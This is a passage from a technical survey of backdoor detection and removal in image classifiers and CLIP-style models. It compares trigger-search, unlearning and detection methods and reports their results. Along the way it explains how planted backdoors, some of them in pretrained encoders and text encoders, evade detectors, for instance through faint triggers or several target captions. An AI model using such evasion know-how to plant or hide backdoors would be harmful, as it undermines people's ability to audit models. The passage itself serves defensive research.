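If detection fails, there is no repair. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, report exactly the same CA and ASR before and after Neural Cleanse for Blended and SIG, which suggests that it flagged no class and left those models alone. The outcome can also vary between studies of the same attack. Wei and colleagues found an ASR of 99.92% for Blended after Neural Cleanse, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found 0.00%. Both studies used CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 10% and trusted sets of 5% of the training data. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who proposed FT-SAM.)

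### When the substitute differs from the real trigger

An invented example shows when unlearning a substitute also removes the real trigger. A classifier scores each sign and labels it "speed limit" if the score is above zero and "stop" if it is below. A clean stop sign scores −4. The attacker's trigger lights up four pixels in the corner, which add 1.5 each and raise the score to +2. Because of a natural shortcut, four pixels in the centre also add 1.5 each when lit. Lighting any four of these eight pixels changes the label, so a trigger search could return any combination of four.

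If unlearning lowers the weights of the four recovered pixels equally until the substitute scores −2, each of those pixels adds 0.5 instead of 1.5.

| Corner pixels among the four recovered | Substitute's score after repair | Real trigger's score after repair | Answer to the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −2 | Stop |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | Stop |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | On the boundary |
| 1 | −2 | +1 | Speed limit |
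| 0 | −2 | +2 | Speed limit |

The substitute trigger stops working in every row, so a defender who used it to test the repair would always see the repair succeed. The real trigger loses one point for each pixel it shares with the substitute, and the repair is reliable only if the two share at least three pixels.

In a deep network, a simulated trigger needs to share internal features with the attacker's trigger rather than pixels. Unlearning a simulated trigger can remove the backdoor even if the two triggers are in different places, as long as they activate the same channels. But if the simulated trigger relies on a natural shortcut, unlearning removes the shortcut and may leave the backdoor intact.

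### Searching and repairing together

I-BAU, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, doesn't identify a target class first. It searches for one perturbation δ that causes the most errors across all the trusted images, and trains the model to resist it:

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)
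$$

Here θ stands for the weights, n is the number of trusted images and C limits the strength of the perturbation. Every image gets the same δ, as it would with a fixed trigger. Because the search maximises the loss on the correct labels, it doesn't matter which wrong class the images move to, or how many classes are targets.

The obvious way to solve this is to alternate between finding δ for the current weights and updating the weights with δ held fixed. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with an existing method for finding universal perturbations, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the outcome varied widely over 20 runs. One reason is that the search rarely finds the worst perturbation. Another is that the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, which the alternating method ignores. The full gradient takes this into account:

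$$
\frac{d}{d\theta}H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}
$$

Alternating training uses only the first term. The second term, which makes this an "implicit" gradient, estimates how the perturbation would change with the weights and how that change would affect the loss. This term matters because the search stops early. If the search had reached an exact maximum inside the limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero and the second term would vanish.

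I-BAU estimates dδ/dθ with a formula that is exact only at such a maximum, so the correction is approximate whenever it is needed. Zeng and colleagues argue that such optimisation methods work despite this inaccuracy. In their tests, I-BAU reduced the ASR faster and more smoothly than the alternating method did.

With 5,000 images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of seven single-target backdoors on CIFAR-10 from above 98% to between 3.42% and 18.30%, and CA fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. In another attack, every class was a target, and the trigger made the model assign each image to the next class in the list. No class stood out, so Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 82.88%. I-BAU reduced it to 10.46%, although CA fell by six points. I-BAU took about seven seconds to bring a typical single-target attack below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. With 100 images, I-BAU reduced the Trojan attack's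 ASR to 4.00%, but CA fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

Other groups got worse results. Wei and colleagues found that I-BAU left an ASR of 63.36% for Input-Aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. A single perturbation shared by all images is a poor substitute for such triggers. They also found that I-BAU left an ASR of 98.31% for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, which this doesn't explain, because BadNets uses the same patch on every image.

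### A separate perturbation for each image

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), proposed by Wei and colleagues, searches for a separate perturbation for each trusted image. These perturbations can imitate triggers that vary between images, but most of those it could find are unrelated to the backdoor. SAU selects the relevant ones by comparing the model being repaired with an unmodified copy of the backdoored model.

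Suppose the trigger makes the original model label a stop sign "speed limit". If the backdoor still works on that sign after some training, the model being repaired must also label it "speed limit". SAU therefore searches for perturbations that make both models give the same wrong label. If a perturbation misleads only one model, or misleads them to different classes, it can't be a trigger that works on both, so unlearning it would lower accuracy for little benefit.

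When the original model gives a perturbed image x̃ the wrong label ỹ, the model under repair gets the penalty

$$
-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\big)
$$

where p is the probability it gives to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.30, and a probability of 0.1 gives 0.11. The penalty pushes the model away from the original's wrong answer but doesn't require the correct one.

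With 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images, SAU reduced the ASR of Blended from 99.92% to 6.14% and that of Input-Aware from 98.26% to 1.27%. On Tiny ImageNet, where I-BAU had failed to remove the BadNets backdoor, SAU cut the ASR to 0.53%, but CA fell from 56.23% to 51.52%.

A repaired model can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images, because ASR counts only the images assigned to the attacker's target class. A triggered stop sign classified as "yield", for example, doesn't raise the ASR unless "yield" is the target. After SAU repaired a Tiny ImageNet model with a Blended backdoor, the ASR was 0.06%, but the model gave the correct class for only 25.27% of triggered images, about half its CA of 50.30%. The blended picture may cause some of these errors by obscuring the original.

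SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed against it on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of WaNet's distortion. Their search could change each pixel value by at most 0.2. WaNet's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, so the real trigger was usually outside the search range. SAU's theoretical guarantee, an upper bound on the backdoor's success, also assumes that the trigger is within that range.

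Raising the limit is an obvious remedy, and Zeng and colleagues found that a large limit had no discernible effect on I-BAU's clean accuracy. A higher limit is riskier for SAU, because a strong enough perturbation made for a single image can turn that image into a picture of another class, making its original label wrong.

### Unlearning a generated trigger with BTI-DBF

For repair, BTI-DBF unlearns the images that its detection generator produces by changing only the suspicious features. To separate those from the clean ones, it first finds a mask m over the features:

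$$
\min_m\;L\big(h(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-L\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)
$$

Here g computes the features and h turns them into an answer. The objective favours a mask that keeps the features needed for correct answers, while the features it leaves out give wrong answers.

*BAN* (2024), which introduced the detector of the same name, identifies a flaw in this step. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the optimisation can set every value to 1. That keeps the first loss low and makes the second one high, because no features remain outside the mask. The generator then has no suspicious features to change. *BAN* separates the features differently and reports that this corrects the problem.

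The generated trigger may be wrong even when the features are well separated. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF closely reproduced the BadNets patch, but its Blended pattern differed greatly from the original. The experiment used these triggers to train a network that cleans incoming images, and the cleaning worked poorly for Blended. A wrong trigger can also make unlearning work poorly, as the pixel example shows.

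Zhu and colleagues report inconsistent results for BTI-DBF against Blended on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, ASR after repair is 5.60% and CA is 83.57%. In another, ASR is 82.60% and CA is 88.87%. The method may be unstable, or the second run may have used a gentler setting.

### Correcting activations without retraining

The methods so far use the substitute to change the model's weights. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) instead use it to measure the trigger's effect inside the network, then reverse that effect. They observed that a trigger pushes a backdoored network's activations in a similar direction on different images but has almost no effect on a clean network.

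Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's output with a stored mean m and variance v:

$$
a=\gamma\,\frac{w^{\top}x-m}{\sqrt{v}}+\beta
$$

The weights w, the scale γ and the offset β keep their trained values. If wᵀx averages 2 on clean stop signs and 5 on the same signs with the trigger, raising m by 3 restores the usual activation on triggered signs. If the trigger also changes the spread of the values, the defender adjusts v too. The defender estimates both adjustments from trusted images with and without the recovered trigger, and can insert such layers into a network that lacks them.

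Li and colleagues prove that the closer the two distributions are, the more often triggered images return to their original class. The proof assumes a simplified two-class model with one hidden layer and normally distributed data, so the support for real networks comes from experiments. Li and colleagues report that the method generally worked better than repairs that retrain the whole network.

The correction would shift clean images too, so in the analysis it applies only to triggered images. The full method also classifies each incoming image as clean or triggered, so the operator can spot an attempted attack.

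This approach is preferable when the defender has recovered a convincing trigger but has very few trusted images, because estimating means and variances takes less data than retraining millions of weights. It is a poor choice when the recovered trigger may be wrong, because the correction would then be wrong too. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so a model shared without the correction is still backdoored.

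### Matching the unlearning to the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues argue that most repairs correct a model's answers but leave traces of the backdoor in its weights, so brief retraining with a few poisoned images can restore the backdoor. They explain this with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. Forgetting is more severe when the two tasks are more closely aligned, meaning they change the weights in similar directions. Zhu and colleagues aim to make the model forget only the backdoor, whereas researchers usually try to prevent forgetting.

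They treat the model's history as three tasks learned in order: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Unlearning is complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered images. Using a linear approximation of the network, they derive that the repair should reverse the weight changes that created the backdoor and move at right angles to the weight changes that matter for clean images. A good substitute image is therefore one that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but a clean model would still classify correctly. An image with an ordinary adversarial perturbation may meet only the first condition.

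The derivation assumes that the backdoor and the clean task changed the weights in perpendicular directions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true. The directions overlap for SIG, Narcissus and Refool (whose trigger imitates a reflection), so removing these backdoors inevitably affects the clean task.

Their algorithm, BI-BAU, has no clean model to consult, so it uses the model under repair, which should become a better stand-in as the backdoor weakens. It alternates between two steps. The first searches for a perturbation of each trusted image that changes no pixel value by more than 25 out of 255. The perturbation should mislead the original model while the model under repair still gives the correct answer. A further term guides how the image's features change:

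$$
\big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\,w_b-w\big\rangle-\cos\!\Big(\beta+\frac{k\pi}{2}\Big)
$$

Here z gives the features that reach the last layer, and w_b and w are that layer's weights in the original model and the model being repaired. The search tries to make the expression large. The first part favours feature changes that match the difference between the two sets of weights, which serves as an estimate of the backdoor's direction. In the second part, β is the angle between the change and the image's own features, and k sets the target angle. At k = 0.8 the target is 108 degrees, so the change mostly leaves the image's features alone, while at k = 0.2 it is 162 degrees and the change cancels much of them. A low k helps against backdoors that overlap with clean features, but it lowers CA.

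The second step trains the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels, alongside ordinary training on clean ones. Its loss on the perturbed images is

$$
\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\frac{\gamma_1}{1+\Delta^{\top}F_u\Delta}+\gamma_2\,\Delta^{\top}F_c\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\theta_b-\theta
$$

where θ_b stands for the original weights. The matrices F_u and F_c measure how much the weights matter for perturbed and clean images respectively. The second term rewards changes to weights that matter for the perturbed images, while the third penalises changes to weights that matter for clean ones.

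Zhu and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using trusted sets of 2,500 images. The averages in the table cover eight attacks, including three not shown. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that can be used without knowing the target class.

| Repair | Average CA | BadNets ASR | Blended ASR | WaNet ASR | SIG ASR | Narcissus ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
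| None | 89.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 28.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.1% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 83.3% | 1.4% | 16.8% |
| I-BAU | 86.8% | 1.5% | 46.4% | 2.8% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 33.8% |
| SAU | 83.8% | 2.4% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 35.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 85.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The largest differences are for the two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus. BI-BAU removed both, but CA fell from 88.81% to 78.29% for SIG and from 91.18% to 82.30% for Narcissus. An attacker who deliberately increases the overlap with the clean task can make the drop in CA larger.

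The results for SIG conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who found an ASR of 1.28% after I-BAU and 1.67% after SAU. Different poisoning rates may explain this. Wei and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, which for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 means every image of the target class, while Zhu and colleagues poisoned 2.5%. Backdoors planted with fewer poisoned images were also harder to remove by fine-tuning.

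Much of BI-BAU's reduction in ASR comes from training on perturbed images. In a test on four attacks, this training without the method's extra terms left an average ASR of 5.32%, compared with 1.60% for the full method. The extra terms made a larger difference when Zhu and colleagues tried to restore the backdoors.

BI-BAU's advantage didn't extend to Tiny ImageNet, where BTI-DBF left an average ASR of 1.40% and a CA of 41.15%. BI-BAU's eight ASR results average 4.4%, although the paper reports an average of 1.90%. BI-BAU's average CA was no higher than BTI-DBF's.

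The comparison also tunes BI-BAU to the type of attack, which a defender wouldn't know. Zhu and colleagues set k to 0.8 for ordinary attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus, and they also changed γ₂ and the learning rate for the harder attacks. To be cautious, a defender could always use the settings for the harder attacks, but this would probably reduce accuracy on models with simpler backdoors, since CA tended to fall when Zhu and colleagues lowered k.

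## Testing CLIP-style models for a backdoor

A backdoor in CLIP can target anything a caption can describe, so a tester has no fixed list of classes to scan. The tester also has more places to look, because the backdoor may be in the image encoder, the text encoder, or a small network that a supplier added to adapt CLIP to one task.

### The problem of the missing label list

One workaround is to train an ordinary classifier on the encoder's output and scan that classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder whose backdoor made its output for triggered images resemble its output for a picture of the digit "one" on a house. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18, just above its threshold of 2, for a classifier of house-number digits. On the same encoder, the index was 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects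 and 1.49 for a classifier of German road signs. The scan worked only when the attacker's target was among the classifier's classes, so a defender would have to guess the right task first.

Trying a long list of texts is slow. According to *SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), Neural Cleanse needs over ten hours for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At that rate, testing the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary would take more than 20 days, and phrases would still be left out.

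The problem is smaller for a defender who will use CLIP for one fixed task, because they can scan that task's labels. Someone who wants to search a photo library with free text, or pass the model on to others, has no fixed set of labels to scan.

### DECREE: testing the image encoder without labels

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, doesn't require knowing the target. It relies on a backdoor giving triggered images nearly the same embedding, whatever they show. In a backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity among 1,024 CIFAR-10 images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

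DECREE therefore searches for the smallest mask and pattern that make all the images look alike to the encoder:

$$
\min_{m,p}\;\lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(\tilde x_i),f(\tilde x_j)\big)>0.99
$$

Here f is the image encoder, N is the number of images in a batch, and x̃ is an image after applying the mask m and pattern p. DECREE divides the size of the mask by the largest size an input can have, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. One search covers the whole encoder, and took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. The images can be unlabelled and come from a different dataset.

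Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose target was a caption. If an attacker uses several captions, such as "a picture of" and "a nice photo of" the same thing, the encoder maps the triggered images to several nearby points instead of one, which weakens the sign DECREE uses to detect a backdoor.

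These results come mostly from easier cases than CLIP. Only 72 of the 333 backdoored encoders were versions of CLIP, and 225 were trained on CIFAR-10. For attacks with an image as the target, the study included only backdoors with an attack success rate of at least 99%. Feng and colleagues also report that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole image, and that it doesn't handle triggers in text.

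### SEER: searching for the trigger and the target together

SEER also searches for a mask and pattern, but it treats the target as a second unknown. It represents the target as a point F in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so gradient descent can move the point while it adjusts the trigger. The search minimises

$$
(1-S)+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert F-F_0\rVert_2
$$

where S is the average cosine similarity between F and the embeddings of the triggered images. The starting point F₀ is the average embedding of all 49,152 vocabulary entries, and the last term keeps F from straying far from it. Random starting points often led the search to a poor solution.

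After each iteration, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to F. In one backdoored model with "airplanes" as the target, that word rose from 34,662nd place to first after one iteration, and related words ranked just below it. In a clean model, the top words had less in common and kept changing.

SEER flags a model if its anomaly index, −ln(1 − S), exceeds 3, which corresponds to a similarity S of about 0.95. Zhu and colleagues tested four kinds of attack in five set-ups, each with ten clean and ten backdoored models. SEER detected 46 of the 50 backdoored models and found the target word in 45, and it flagged none of the clean models. It detected all ten models with a Blended trigger that covered the whole image, probably because the index depends on similarity, not mask size.

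The threshold is close to both the highest average index for clean models among the five set-ups, 2.63, and the lowest for backdoored models, 3.25. All five targets were single words. If the target were a phrase, the search might come close to it, since the point F can lie anywhere near the vocabulary, but the ranking would return only single words and the defender would have to guess the rest.

### Triggers in the text

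An attacker can also put the trigger in the text. A made-up word such as "zzzz" might cause the text encoder to return the embedding of "cat" whatever else the sentence contains. DECREE and SEER alter only images, so they don't test for text triggers.

Text is harder to search because it can't change in small steps, and the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. With CLIP's vocabulary, there are about 119 trillion possible triggers of three tokens (the words or parts of words that the encoder reads). AMDET, from *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this search by inserting an artificial token into ordinary sentences and adjusting its embedding by gradient descent. The resulting embedding needn't correspond to any real word.

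AMDET looks for a token that makes the encoder's outputs for all the tokens in a sentence similar. Real triggers have this effect because most of the information in the other tokens' outputs comes from the trigger. In the models studied, the average similarity between tokens was typically around 0.8 when a sentence contained the trigger, well above that of ordinary sentences. On 3,600 clean and backdoored models, AMDET reached an F1 score of 89.90%, which combines the share of backdoors detected with the share of flags that are correct. One test took about five minutes.

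Some backdoors in models that answer questions about images work only when the image and the question each contain part of the trigger. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for both parts together.

### Prompt tuning and faint triggers

A backdoor can leave both encoders unchanged. In prompt tuning, a supplier freezes CLIP and trains a small network that turns each image's embedding into a few extra tokens. The text encoder combines these tokens with the class name, so the embedding of the label "cat" varies slightly from image to image.

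Prompt-tuning BadCLIP, the attack by Bai et al., exploits this. Its trigger changes every pixel by at most 4 out of 255 and hardly moves the image's embedding, but it makes the small network output very different tokens. These tokens change the labels' embeddings, so the trigger doesn't need to move the image's embedding towards "cat". A test of the image encoder, such as DECREE, can't find this backdoor because the attack leaves the encoder unchanged.

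Mask size is also a poor measure of such a faint trigger. A solid patch of 16 × 16 pixels has a mask of size 256. Changing every pixel of a mid-grey 224 × 224 image by 4 out of 255, using a black and white pattern, requires a mask value of about 0.03 everywhere, which adds up to about 1,570, six times the size of the patch's mask. A search that penalises mask size therefore tends to change a few pixels strongly, which can mislead a clean model too.

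Jindal and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to prompt-tuned models. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the triggers it found made the model assign over 99% of images to the class under test, whether or not the model had a backdoor. Across ten datasets, the highest anomaly score averaged 8.87 for clean models and between 9.9 and 10.8 for backdoored ones, so a threshold of 2 could not separate them.

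The adaptation of Neural Cleanse to CLIP may account for some of its failures. Faint triggers don't explain all of them, since the method identified the target in only two of ten models with a plainly visible Blended trigger, though it had earlier detected faint chessboard patterns in small CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### How CLIP-Inspector works

CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the mask with a limit on how much each pixel can change. For every candidate label c, it searches for one pattern δ that moves unrelated pictures to that label:

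$$
\min_{\delta}\;-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}
$$

D is the set of pictures, and l is the cosine similarity between a picture and a label after the small network has adjusted the label. The expression in brackets is the margin, which is the label's similarity minus the highest similarity of any other label. In tests on prompt-tuning BadCLIP, triggers found this way had an average ASR of 91.09%, compared with 77.66% when the search raised the label's own similarity without accounting for other labels.

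The constraint lets each pixel value change by at most 4 out of 255, the same limit that prompt-tuning BadCLIP uses. The test also found working patterns for a Blended trigger at least ten times as strong, so it isn't specific to that attack. As with Xiang and colleagues' chessboards, a pattern much weaker than the trigger can activate a backdoor.

The search makes one pass through 1,000 unlabelled pictures in batches of 32, so it adjusts each pattern only 32 times. This is enough to find a working pattern for a backdoored label, but usually not for a clean one. In the Caltech101 model backdoored with prompt-tuning BadCLIP, the pattern for the target class worked on 94.74% of held-out pictures. In the clean model, no class's pattern worked on more than about 34%.

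CLIP-Inspector then combines the two signs of a backdoor, a high ASR and a low loss:

$$
s_c=\frac{A_c-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}-\frac{L_c-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}
$$

A is the ASR of the pattern for label c, and L is the pattern's average loss during the search. The means μ and standard deviations σ are over all labels. The method standardises these scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

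The search doesn't depend on where the backdoor is. Jindal and colleagues planted three backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, without using a prompt network, and CLIP-Inspector detected all three with the same settings.

### What 47 out of 50 means

For each of ten datasets, Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four with different backdoors. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models (94%). Labeling every model as backdoored would have been 80% accurate, since 40 of them were.

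CLIP-Inspector detected 38 of the 40 backdoored models and cleared nine of the ten clean ones. It missed a WaNet backdoor in a texture classifier and a prompt-tuning BadCLIP backdoor in a satellite-image classifier, and it wrongly flagged a clean classifier of aircraft types. One false alarm among ten clean models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 regardless of what fraction of the models are backdoored. The table compares CLIP-Inspector with Neural Cleanse and with Pixel Backdoor, which looks for triggers that change few pixels.

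| Method | AUROC | Correct targets found (of 40) | Wrong classes flagged | Time for 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | Under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |

CLIP-Inspector identified the correct target class in one fewer model than it detected as backdoored, so it must have flagged one backdoored model for the wrong class. That model counts as a success in the 94% figure, but the wrong class would mislead a defender who went on to repair the model.

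Jindal and colleagues also gave the test up to 50 candidate labels per model and always included the target, which a defender may not be able to do. For ImageNet, they chose 50 of the 1,000 classes. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to scan all 1,000, which could take up to 20 hours at the same speed. The method never searches for a target phrase that isn't on the list.

A threshold of 2 looks too low for 50 labels. If clean scores were independent and normally distributed, at least one label would exceed it in about 68% of clean models, and keeping false alarms to 5% would take a threshold of about 3.1. But only one of the ten clean models was flagged, and their highest scores averaged 0.74. This is probably because of another rule, which Jindal and colleagues mention in a test against an adaptive attacker, that a score is invalid if the pattern's ASR is below 50%. The rule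 would have excluded every class on the clean Caltech101 model. The published algorithm doesn't include this rule, so anyone who follows it as written could get many more false alarms.

One threshold also can't suit every list of labels. With n labels, the highest possible standardised score is √(n − 1), which a label reaches when the other n − 1 are identical. This limit is 7 for 50 labels but only 3 for the ten satellite-image classes, so a threshold of 3.1 would miss every backdoor in that classifier. Jindal and colleagues attribute their errors to classes that are hard to tell apart, but the short list may be part of the reason the test missed the satellite-image model.

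### Repairing the model with the recovered pattern

The pattern for the flagged label can also stand in for the real trigger during unlearning, which here means briefly fine-tuning the prompt network on labelled images from the task. Jindal and colleagues compared this method with three other ways of fine-tuning and averaged the results over ten datasets and five attacks.

| Images used for fine-tuning | CA after | ASR after |
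|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Clean images | 81.4% | 64.6% |
| Images with random noise | 81.0% | 52.7% |
| Images with the pattern for a wrong label | 80.3% | 47.0% |
| Images with the pattern for the flagged label | 80.8% | 6.1% |

The most useful comparison is with the pattern found for a wrong label, because it came from the same search and had the same strength limit. Its much weaker effect suggests that the correct pattern activates the same mechanism as the attacker's trigger. The difference appeared even with WaNet, whose distortion looks nothing like an added pattern. The correct pattern cut WaNet's ASR from 92.7% to 5.3%, while the wrong one left it at 70.0%.

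CA was almost the same after both repairs, so a defender couldn't use it to notice that they had unlearned the wrong pattern.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A correct detection doesn't always mean that someone attacked the model. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes a CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions (CC3M) with no added poison. The researchers ranked the training images by how isolated their embeddings were and looked through the most isolated ones. They found 798 near-identical pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Carlini and Terzis needed only about 300 poisoned pairs in the same dataset to plant a backdoor on purpose.

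The researchers then used an adapted version of Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger linked to the cake pictures. The pattern they found had an ASR of 92.38% on ImageNet pictures. When they searched a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP, they found a pattern with an ASR of 98.92%.

A high ASR is weak evidence by itself, because Neural Cleanse can find a pattern that works for almost any class. The resemblance between the recovered patterns and the cake pictures is stronger evidence. The link to the public model is less certain, because OpenCLIP trained it on CC12M, and the researchers counted the 798 copies in a different collection. Training a model without those pictures and repeating the search would test more directly whether they caused the backdoor.

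Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness on the text side of OpenAI's official CLIP, which has features that behave like a backdoor although nobody planted them. To flag only deliberate backdoors, AMDET filters out these features by examining how the loss changes around the recovered token.

An inspector checking whether a supplier tampered with a model should filter out accidental backdoors, but an operator checking whether outsiders can control the model should keep them, because they are about as dangerous as planted ones. The same is true of natural shortcuts in classifiers.

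Accidental backdoors also make it harder to choose a threshold. Jindal and colleagues recommend calibrating on models known to be clean, but a popular public model that nobody attacked may still have an accidental backdoor. If that backdoor produces a high score, a defender who treats the score as normal will set the threshold too high and may miss a planted backdoor of the same strength.

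## Repairing CLIP-style and generative vision-language models

A defender can repair a CLIP model by retraining both encoders, changing only the neurons that the backdoor uses, or freezing the encoders and training a small added component. Unlike repairs to an ordinary classifier, all three must preserve the model's ability to match images with any text a user might write. The choice also affects whether the repair removes the backdoor from the weights or only disables it for one task.

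### Retraining both encoders on clean pairs

The simplest repair continues CLIP's own training on clean image-caption pairs. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the embeddings of image i and its caption, scaled to length 1. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

$$
L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]
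$$

The two terms are the errors in matching images to captions and captions to images, and 1/τ is the learned factor that multiplies the similarities. Training on clean data corrects little in the model, as with plain fine-tuning of a classifier. *InverTune* reports a test with 500,000 pairs on a CLIP model with a dual-embedding BadCLIP backdoor, in which the ASR fell only from 98.36% to 86.03%, and CA fell from 58.32% to 54.16%.

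CleanCLIP adds a loss within each modality. It makes an altered copy of every image and every caption, with embeddings ũ and ṽ, and trains each encoder to match the original to its own copy:

$$
L_{\text{self}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot\tilde v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot\tilde v_j/\tau}}\right]
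$$

The full loss is λ₁L_CLIP + λ₂L_self, usually with both weights set to 1. The backdoor is a false link between pictures and captions, but the added loss, L_self, never compares the two. It trains the image encoder to arrange pictures by what they show, in the hope that a stop sign with a trigger ends up near other stop signs instead of near the target's captions. The effect is indirect because the trigger never appears in this training.

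Whether CleanCLIP works depends on how the supplier trained the model. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in some models trained with the CLIP loss alone and in others trained with an added within-modality loss. CleanCLIP removed the backdoors from the first group but not from the second, even after extensive tuning. This is likely because the second group had already learned what CleanCLIP's extra loss trains for, so applying that loss changed little. Training with the added loss also gave better zero-shot accuracy, so the models a defender would most want to keep were harder to repair.

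PAR, by Singh and colleagues, makes the model move. In outline, it minimises

$$
L_{\text{PAR}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}-\min(D,c)
$$

where D is the average distance between the embeddings that the model now gives the trusted images and captions and those that the poisoned model gave them. At the start the two models are identical and D is zero. Subtracting D rewards the model for leaving its poisoned state, while the CLIP loss keeps images and captions matched in the new positions. The cap c stops the push once the embeddings have moved far enough, and a higher cap removes more of the backdoor but lowers CA. Feature Shift Tuning uses a similar idea for classifiers, but it pushes only the last layer away from its old weights.

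PAR does not identify which direction leads away from the backdoor, and its results vary widely. In *InverTune*'s tests against dual-embedding BadCLIP, PAR left an ASR of 1.17% on one convolutional image encoder and 76.37% on ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes images in 32 × 32-pixel patches. On a smaller convolutional encoder, the ASR after repair was 11.72% when the target was "ski" and 36.07% when it was "lemon".

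### InverTune: target, trigger, neurons

InverTune reconstructs the trigger first and then changes only the neurons that respond to it. Its first stage looks for the target by computing a universal adversarial perturbation r, one change that pushes all the trusted images away from their correct labels and towards whichever wrong label is nearest. The search doesn't favour any particular wrong label. In a backdoored model, however, the attacker has made one label unusually easy to reach, so the perturbation tends to lead there. InverTune then picks the label whose share of the predictions rises most:

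$$
\hat t=\arg\max_{y}\big[P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big]
$$

On the model with the dual-embedding BadCLIP backdoor, whose target was "mushroom", the number of ImageNet test pictures classified as mushrooms rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The method also identified the right target for five other attacks, but sometimes by a small margin. With WaNet, the share of pictures classified as "mushroom" rose by 26.38 percentage points, and the share classified as "agaric", another fungus, rose by 25.99.

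The second stage searches for a mask m and a pattern that turn a trusted image x into a triggered one x̃. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$
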